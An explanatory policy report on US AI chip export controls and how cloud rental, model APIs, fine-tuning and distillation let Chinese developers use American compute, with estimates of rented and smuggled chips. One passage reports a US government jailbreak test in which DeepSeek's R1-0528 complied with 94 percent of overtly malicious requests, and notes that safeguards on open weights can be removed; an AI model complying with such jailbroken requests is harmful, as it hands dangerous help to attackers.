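# Chip export controls and remote access: can cloud rental, model APIs, fine-tuning and distillation be controlled?

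## What chip export controls cover, and how AI is used from a distance

The United States requires a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these export controls. Such controls developed around physical goods, such as machine tools, missile parts and, since 2022, the processors that companies use to build and run AI. But people can use AI chips from another continent. A developer in Shanghai can send a program to a data center in Malaysia, run it on chips that nobody may ship to Shanghai without a license, and download the result. The same developer can also use an American company's model over the internet without buying or renting any chips. People who work on these controls disagree about how far such remote access undermines them, and about whether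 governments or companies can control it.

### What the chips do

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the weights, layer after layer. Each calculation is simple, but there are a great many, and most don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once is useful. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 528 units for this kind of arithmetic. Glenn Lockwood's technical note *peak FLOPS* calculates that, with each unit doing 1,024 operations per clock tick and 1.83 billion ticks a second, the chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second. "Compute" is the field's term for this kind of computing power, measured in operations or in chips multiplied by time.

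Developers use compute for training, fine-tuning and inference. Training creates the model's weights. A program sets the weights to random numbers, has the model predict the next piece of a text, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of words. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, on a much smaller set of examples, to change what it does. Inference is running the model to get answers, which doesn't change the weights.

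By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak, a fairly ordinary rate, would need about 4.2 million hours, so 5,000 of them would need about five weeks. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take about 42 chip-hours. A single answer of 1,000 tokens takes very little computation, but thirty billion such answers take as much as the whole training run.

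Processing speed usually limits training, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, more often limits inference, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank critical of such sales. The H200, the chip at the center of the current trade dispute, has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is better at inference even though it does arithmetic no faster.

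### How American rules measure a chip

BIS sorts chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The result is a sum over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, where one step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by bit length offsets this. For example, 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

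Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the numbers because they are zero. Sparsity doubles the rate on paper, and BIS doesn't count it, so the rate to use is half of 3,958, or 1,979. That already includes the factor of 2, so the H100's score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate gives the same result except for rounding: 989.4 × 16 = 15,830. Using the listed figure by mistake gives 31,664, which would put the H100 above the current limit of 21,000 for chips that China can hope to buy.

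Under the 2023 rule, a data-center chip falls into the strictest class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by selling several small chips in place of one large one. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

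### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips for China and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips to stay under the limits. A year later BIS rewrote the test around total processing performance (TPP), which brought both chips under the controls. The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more countries and set a presumption of denial for buyers headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing chips worldwide that also controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would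 not enforce the rule. Meanwhile, policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly. The government restricted the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules, in April 2025, began to license it in July, and in August announced a plan to take 15 percent of the proceeds, as Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200. It tightened controls again on 19 November 2026 with the remote-access rule, which requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China and other listed countries. The same rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

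### What China may buy now

As of early December 2026, Nvidia may, with a license, sell China the H200 and weaker chips that are also sold in the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Stronger chips, including Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, face a presumption of denial. President Trump said in Shenzhen in November that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, according to ChinaTechNews in *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

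As conditions of the license, the exporter must certify that its exports will not delay American customers' orders, and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The rule also takes account of remote access by requiring the applicant to list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are there.

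By November BIS had approved licenses for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send to China, according to records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Far fewer have reached users in mainland China, because Beijing restricts the imports to push its companies toward domestic chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were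 waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with the revenue, because $2.4 billion would buy 600,000 chips only at $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs.

The licenses remain in place. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) still treated their withdrawal as one scenario among others. So Washington will license the H200 for China, but Nvidia does not ship it there for now. Beijing's import policy therefore adds to the reasons American controls already give Chinese developers to look abroad for American chips.

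### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the early rules mainly by military use, which here includes intelligence work. It argued in 2023 that advanced chips matter for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, because AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of all these.

Officials also want to keep the United States ahead of China. The rule that allowed H200 sales to China cites America's "technological superiority", and BIS presents the cap on volumes as a way to stop China's computing capacity from overtaking that of the United States. The size of the remaining lead depends on how many chips are exported. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from chips made in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would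 cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, or how much American companies would use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Export controls also aim to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to anyone who might misuse them. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this most directly by controlling model weights, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run and change the model without permission.

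Remote access affects each of these aims differently. If the aim is a lead, the number of chips Chinese developers can use matters, and the chips' location hardly does. Location matters more for military purposes, because an army has reason to be wary of a machine that a foreign owner can switch off. A government worried about dangerous capabilities has to consider who ends up with the weights of a capable model.

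### Four ways to use AI without owning the chips

A developer without chips can rent them, use someone else's model through an API, have a provider fine-tune a model, or train its own model on another model's answers. These options differ a good deal in what the developer still has after the provider closes the account.

| Route | What the user receives | What stays with the provider | What the provider can withdraw |
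|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Computing time, and any files the user makes with it | The chips | Further computing time, but not weights the user has already downloaded |
| Calling a model API | Answers | The chips and the weights | All further answers, but not those the user has saved |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Use of an adapted model | The chips, the original weights and usually the adapted ones | The adapted model, but not the user's training examples |
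| Distilling outputs | Answers, from which the user trains a new model | The weights of the original model | Further answers, but not the new model |

Renting chips gives the customer the most freedom. The cloud company provides machines for an hour or a year, and the customer decides whether to train a model from scratch, fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), or serve answers to the public. The cloud company knows who pays and how many chips are busy, but it may know little about the work. Nvidia advertises a "confidential computing" mode for the H100 that isolates an entire workload. If the cloud company ends the contract halfway through a training run, the customer loses the remaining time but keeps the latest saved copy of the weights if it stored one elsewhere.

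A model API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model on the provider's servers, is much closer to an ordinary service. Every request passes through the provider's software, so the provider can refuse it, log it, or change the model overnight. Users lose access when their account closes, but they keep the text they received, such as answers, computer code or a plan. This matters little for most customers, but a single answer can be enough to cause harm if it contains the missing step in making a weapon, and the provider cannot retract it.

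With fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them. The provider often stores the result as a small set of extra numbers alongside the original model, and the customer sees only the changed behavior. The provider can cut off access to the fine-tuned model by deleting those numbers, but the customer still has the examples and can use them to fine-tune a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Some providers also fine-tune open-weight models and let the customer download the result, which the provider then can't take back.

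Distillation is the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The user queries the teacher through an API, as any customer would, and ends up with a model of their own. The teacher's weights never leave the provider, but the student has its own weights and whatever ability it learned from the teacher. Training and running the student still takes chips, so distillation is easily combined with cloud rental. A developer can buy answers from an American model, rent chips in Southeast Asia to train a student on those answers, and bring the finished weights home on a disk. The developer keeps the student even if the American company then closes the account and the data center cancels the lease.

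## The main views on whether remote access undoes chip controls

A developer who combines rental with distillation does not need to import a chip. People in Washington draw different conclusions from this. Some would extend the controls to the cloud and to model APIs. Others think that tight controls help Huawei more than the United States, that renting out chips is safer than selling them, or that governments are controlling the wrong thing. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what controls are for, and many of them have money or political standing at stake. Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, when much of the argument took place, Chinese companies could lawfully rent most of the chips they could not buy.

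### Close every route

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has argued that chip controls work but that remote access weakens them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese labs have excellent engineers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. A lab with more chips can also find better training methods, because it can run more experiments. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as models take over more of the research.

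If that is right, Chinese labs should be far behind, but Anthropic itself says they trail by months. It attributes this to smuggling and offshore data centers, which give them American compute, and to distillation, which gives them American know-how. Anthropic forecasts that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if both channels are closed, but the paper does not derive that figure.

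Anthropic wants rented compute and distillation closed off together, partly because each affects the other. A lab with less rented compute can do less with the answers it has collected from other companies' models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that distillation is another way labs have adapted to the controls, after stockpiling, smuggling, front companies and offshore clusters. It recommends sanctions in stages, arguing that a lab loses very little when a provider bans its accounts and can replace them within hours. It also concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a lab gains from any one campaign.

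In Congress, the fullest statement of this view is the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), published in April. The Committee would treat remote access to controlled chips, or to the abilities of advanced models, as equivalent to an export, and would treat distillation through fraudulent accounts as industrial espionage. It argues that who uses a chip matters more than where the chip is. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, likewise objected to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy" in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026).

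The main bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled items. Its sponsor, New York Republican Mike Lawler, argued that controls are "only as strong as the weakest link" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The House passed it on 12 January 2026. FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which lists sponsors from both parties, including Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden in the Senate. In February, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) gave senators the example of Tencent, which could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips but had secured the use of 15,000 of them through a Japanese cloud company without breaking any export rule.

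Supporters of the bill disagree about how much it should cover. The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, finds the Senate version too narrow. That version covers the rental of bare machines, so a customer could avoid it by switching to a managed service that runs the training for them. But the brief warns that a law covering every kind of online software could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary services, and it asks Congress to set careful limits if it wants BIS to control access to models.

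Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since added another reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Rhodium Group connects this to chips by arguing that if powerful AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can safely do so only if China does too. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again paired talks with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls". Chinese commentators see a contradiction. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Xiang Ligang, objects that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

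The case for closing every route is hard to test so far, because its supporters credit the controls for any lag in Chinese labs and blame loopholes for the lag being small. Chinese executives provide more useful evidence, since they have little reason to make American policy look effective. ARI quotes a vice president of Tencent's cloud business who named the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources as the company's most severe problem in developing AI. The remote-access rule may also provide a rough test. If rented chips were keeping Chinese labs close, those labs should fall further behind, provided that BIS can enforce the rule.

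Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls. It competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the coverage that Stan describes, and it needs scarce chips. It has also given up revenue by refusing, since September 2025, customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. The Select Committee exists to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so it is likely to consider that competition serious. IAPS does not sell chips or models.

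### Keep China dependent on American chips

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and led it until he resigned on 12 November 2026, argued for years that restrictions would strengthen Nvidia's rivals. In June 2025, he warned that if the United States stayed out of the Chinese market, "Huawei has got China covered, and Huawei has got everybody else covered", Tom's Hardware reported.

The argument is that a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, even if they are worse. Its money funds Huawei's next chip, and its engineers find faults in the current one and rewrite their software to run on it. Most Chinese developers still rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which gives them a reason to keep choosing Nvidia. Once they have moved their programs to another system, they no longer have that reason, and Washington can no longer threaten them with a cutoff. Huawei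 can then sell the same chips and software in other countries. According to eWeek's *Davos 2026*, the chip industry accepts that restrictions may delay China but holds that they also push Beijing to put self-sufficiency first.

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic and the Select Committee cite the case as a reason for better enforcement. Someone who agrees with Huang can read it as evidence that determined buyers get the chips anyway, while law-abiding sellers lose the business.

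David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, holds a more limited version of this view. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reported in July 2025 that he opposed selling China the latest chips but wanted to take market share from Huawei. He called the H20, which Nvidia was about to start selling there again, a "deprecated chip". In September he wrote that American companies must be free to sell "the American technology stack abroad", subject to security requirements, according to Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025). Sacks and Amodei therefore agreed in 2025 that the best chips should stay out of China, but they differ over older ones. The H200 policy of January 2026 is close to what Sacks recommended.

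Remote access looks fairly harmless from this point of view. A Chinese developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still writes programs for Nvidia's software, and the rent still supports demand for American chips. If Washington blocks such rentals, the developer has one more reason to learn to use Huawei's chips.

Amodei argued in January 2026 that spreading American equipment abroad may make sense for telecoms networks, but that AI matters too much for that approach, Analytics India Magazine reported. The same month he likened selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Others dispute that Huawei is much of a threat yet. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000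 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the United States' 6.89 million.

Anthropic also points out that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls began. This is true, but it only partly answers Huang. State money can build a factory without persuading Alibaba or Tencent to use its chips, and the controls do push reluctant companies to buy them. The stronger objection to Huang's argument is that Chinese companies can stay dependent on foreign chips only if Beijing allows it. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor association whom the Select Committee quotes, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". A government that turns away licensed H200s to protect its own chipmakers is unlikely to let its companies remain dependent on a foreign supplier.

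Chinese commentators share Huang's prediction. Experts told Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, that further curbs could prompt more homegrown innovation. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, and the Chinese government would like US officials to believe that controls are futile. Huang had a more obvious interest, since he owned about 3.61 percent of Nvidia when he left, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). That stake was worth roughly $145 billion at the company's value of about $4 trillion. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was advising an administration that had made exports of American AI an official goal.

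### Rent, but do not sell

A chip can be used for years after it is sold, and the seller cannot control how, but a cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip the same day. Anyone who accepts that China will get some American compute might therefore prefer that Chinese companies rent it under supervision from American cloud companies.

The idea builds on earlier work on cloud computing as a point of control. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do, and report risky ones to the government. They noted that a regulator can set how much compute a cloud customer gets and suspend access at any time, both advantages over limits on chip sales. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described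 cloud providers as intermediaries that could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. They argued that a provider can often distinguish large-scale training from inference, and count the operations used, from information it largely has already, without reading the customer's data.

Egan and Heim presented identity checks as a way to close gaps in the export controls, so people who want to shut Chinese customers out can use the same research. Neither paper argues for serving Chinese labs. Whether supervised rental is an alternative to prohibition depends on what the government does with the information. A license requirement could serve either policy because officials can grant or refuse licenses.

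Rhodium Group examined such a bargain in December 2026, in a scenario where Trump channels Chinese remote access through the largest American cloud companies. Rhodium does not recommend it, and estimates that it would leave the United States with a smaller lead in compute than strict enforcement would. It also concludes that the government would first have to close off smuggling and unregulated rental. That seems right, because a Chinese company has little reason to rent from an American cloud provider that reports to Washington if it can rent the same chips from a provider that doesn't.

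A cloud provider's leverage over a customer depends on the workload. Cutting off access in the second week of a five-week training run prevents most of the run, but by the sixth week the customer has the finished weights. With inference, the leverage lasts as long as the service, because an app that answers its users on rented chips stops working when access ends. According to the Select Committee, Chinese companies use offshore data centers to train their most advanced models and leave much of the simpler inference to domestic chips. The provider's leverage is therefore weakest for the work these companies most want to do abroad. Cutting them off would still have some effect, because models become outdated quickly and a lab that loses its chips in March may have no successor ready in September.

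Another difficulty is that a cloud company earns money from the customer it is supposed to watch. It may also hesitate to tell the government what it sees. John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the June 2026 bill on identity checks, say that providers face serious legal risks if they disclose customers' records. And a Chinese company that expects Washington to cut off its access one day will keep a second supplier, probably a domestic one, however good the rental terms are. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would earn the rental income, and Nvidia would sell them the chips, so all four have a reason to prefer rental to prohibition.

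### Guard against particular dangers

Limits on chips restrict computation in general, most of which is harmless. The same processors can train a model to translate novels or to find flaws in banking software. Critics of denying access as a strategy would rather focus on the few AI abilities that could do great damage, and on making society more resilient.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting who gets the technology. They write that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Keeping AI in a few hands therefore needs extraordinary international coordination and becomes harder over time. They also warn that such a policy encourages governments to rely on a barrier that may fail all at once. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November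 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against the risks.

This view suggests that closing the cloud to Chinese companies would be costly and cause only a modest delay. It would be better to invest in fixing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, and testing models for specific dangerous skills. These measures help against attackers of any nationality, including those who download a model without renting anything.

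Defenders of open-weight models, including Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, have asked critics to show marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish it. Models have improved enormously since then, so their finding is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the question is still a good one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks which abilities the lead over China covers, how large it is and how long it will last. He accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but doubts that a small advantage in models outweighs manufacturing, energy or alliances.

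Anthropic replies that a lab can't prevent misuse of a dangerous ability once it has published the model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It also cites a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. If Chinese labs publish capable models with weak safeguards, slowing those labs is one way to slow the spread of dangerous abilities to everyone else.

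Yet an example from the same paper also supports resilience. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own, and within a month Firefox's developers had fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. They could do this before attackers had a comparable model. Chip controls might provide some of the time needed to build resilience.

Kapoor and Narayanan are academics with less money at stake than the companies, though their reputations are tied to the view that society absorbs AI gradually. Open-weight models have wealthier backers. They are a main product of several Chinese labs, and Nvidia gains when more people run models on their own chips. The issue has also become part of the other disputes. According to Rhodium Group, Sacks suggested that Huang's critics acted partly because of Nvidia's support for open-source AI.

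### The five questions that divide them

These positions rest on different answers to five questions.

1. **How much does rented compute matter?** If Chinese developers rent only a little, closing the cloud costs American companies business and slows hardly anyone. IAPS cites reports suggesting that rental could raise China's access to advanced compute by 60 percent in 2026, which would be far too much to ignore.

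2. **Can governments enforce rules on rental?** The chips may be in Malaysia, the customer in Singapore and the parent company in Shenzhen. If officials can't trace that chain, prohibition fails, but so does supervised rental, because both depend on knowing who the customer is.

3. **Does distillation replace compute, or only add to it?** If a lab with few chips can copy most of what an American model does, chip controls protect very little. If distillation works well only for labs that already have plenty of compute, then limits on chips restrain it too, as Anthropic maintains.

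4. **Can providers tell distillers from customers?** A software company and a rival lab may both send a model thousands of programming problems a day. Providers that can separate the two can keep their APIs open and ban the distillers. Otherwise they have to choose between intrusive checks on everyone and letting some distillation go on.

5. **How much is it worth to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities?** For Anthropic, a year or two is enough to make AI development safer and to negotiate with Beijing from strength. For those who put resilience first, the value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Eighteen months is a long time for a software maintainer who spends it fixing flaws, and worth very little to a hospital that goes on running the same old system.

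## How much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad, and what it gives them

Chinese companies rent enough American chips abroad that Washington has written a rule about it, but nobody has published the total. The public evidence is a few known deals and several estimates based partly on those deals.

### The documented cases

INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, according to Introl's early 2026 article *Remote Access Security Act*. A Blackwell B200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so even this small deal could provide enough computing power to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in about a month. Tencent's arrangement in Japan, for 15,000 Blackwells, is more than six times as large. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, reportedly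 imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). But US officials suspect that some of these chips ended up in China.

There is no public chip count for other large users. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also has a large cluster in Johor, through the American cloud company Oracle, and data centers in Finland. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan for data centers in Southeast Asia, which was 64 percent of a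 total of almost $30 billion. The loan gives only a rough idea of how many chips ByteDance plans to use, because some of the money will go to buildings and power equipment.

The case that did most to change American policy involved Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, whose benchmark scores came close to those of the best American models. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally, and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cited Bloomberg in August. The reviewers were drawing up one list of countries with black markets that move restricted chips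 into China, and another of countries where Chinese companies used such chips remotely, even though this was legal.

Kimi K3 is weaker evidence about rental than the reaction to it suggests. Nobody has published how many chips Moonshot used to train the model, or where they were. Some of the chips Moonshot rents may be in China, since Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe it renting banned Nvidia servers there. The filings list the servers' owner as a drone distributor, whose supplier was part of a company that sells liquor online. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the chips count as both smuggled and rented, so an estimate that adds the two categories could count them twice.

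### The estimates

Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. This works well enough for training but undervalues chips suited to inference, such as the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, gives the fullest breakdown of China's computing power. Legal purchases and Chinese production are easier to estimate than rentals, because much of the information comes from company reports. For rentals, it assigns each known overseas cluster a range of possible sizes. It adds ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A simulation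 then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and adds them up. The method is reasonable, but the results can't be more accurate than the ranges, and the largest unknown is ByteDance's cluster in Johor.

The think tank IFP published a second estimate in an October study. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of the study, reports that IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggling and foreign cloud services. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates smuggling alone. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, then allowed for undetected cases.

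| Origin of the compute | ChinaTalk's median and 90 percent range, in H100-equivalents | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | IFP: 1 million in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 |
| Made in China | 0.90 million (0.56 to 1.1 million) | |
| Bought legally | 0.46 million (0.40 to 0.57 million) | Grunewald: about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland since December 2025 |
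| Smuggled | 0.45 million (0.19 to 1.35 million) | Epoch AI: 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million) through 2025 |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | IFP: 4.6 million in 2026, 8.8 million in 2027 |

ChinaTalk and IFP both estimate that Chinese developers rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. That is 36 percent of China's total compute by ChinaTalk's count and about 22 percent by IFP's, because IFP's total is much larger. IAPS cites reports that rental could raise China's compute by 60 percent. This roughly matches ChinaTalk's figures, in which 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents add 57 percent to the 1.8 million that China holds at home.

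The agreement may offer limited reassurance, since researchers in this small field read the same news stories. The rented chips counted so far, from INF Tech, Tencent and Megaspeed, total less than 400,000 H100-equivalents, even if every chip Megaspeed imported was a B200 and stayed in a rental data center. To reach a million, the rest would have to come from ByteDance, Alibaba and unidentified customers.

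In a companion article under the same title, ChinaTalk also worked backward from demand. It estimated how much work Chinese AI models do and how many chips that would take, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The estimate depends heavily on the share of China's chips running at a given moment, which ChinaTalk assumes is 20 percent, within a range of 10 to 30. At 10 percent, the same work would need about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30 percent about 1.9 million. The match between the two methods may therefore be partly luck.

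Using data center records, Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The estimate covers data centers of all kinds, so it can't be converted into a number of AI chips. The gap between the two figures shows how little is known about who uses these data centers.

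Many comparisons of computing power in the United States and China leave out rental. For example, the totals for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* exclude offshore cloud compute and smuggled chips. Arguments that use ownership figures to show China is far behind therefore omit two of the main ways its companies get American compute.

### The 1.5 gigawatts

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has published a much larger figure, but it covers chips inside China rather than chips rented abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats the firm's finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. With cooling and networking, a recent Nvidia chip needs roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 to 1.1 million of them. If most were Blackwells, that would be well above Epoch AI's upper estimate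 for smuggling through 2025, though the SemiAnalysis figure also includes 2026.

SemiAnalysis's public evidence comes from customs data. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's statistics and as an import from Taiwan in China's. The server imports that China reports from Taiwan are worth 75 times the exports that Taiwan reports to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of an AI server. Juniewicz found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025,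 while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

For 2026, SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion in the trade statistics. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, less than a third of the number implied by 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate relies on earlier years, private sources and data that the firm sells to subscribers. The trade pattern is good evidence of large-scale smuggling but weaker evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure. It provides no evidence about rental, because the trade figures exclude chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers from there.

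### What closing the cloud would do by itself

In December 2026 Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, under two policies. Under supervised rental from American cloud companies, the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 times by 2030, or 3 times if China expands its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, the lead in 2027 is 12 times instead of 6.

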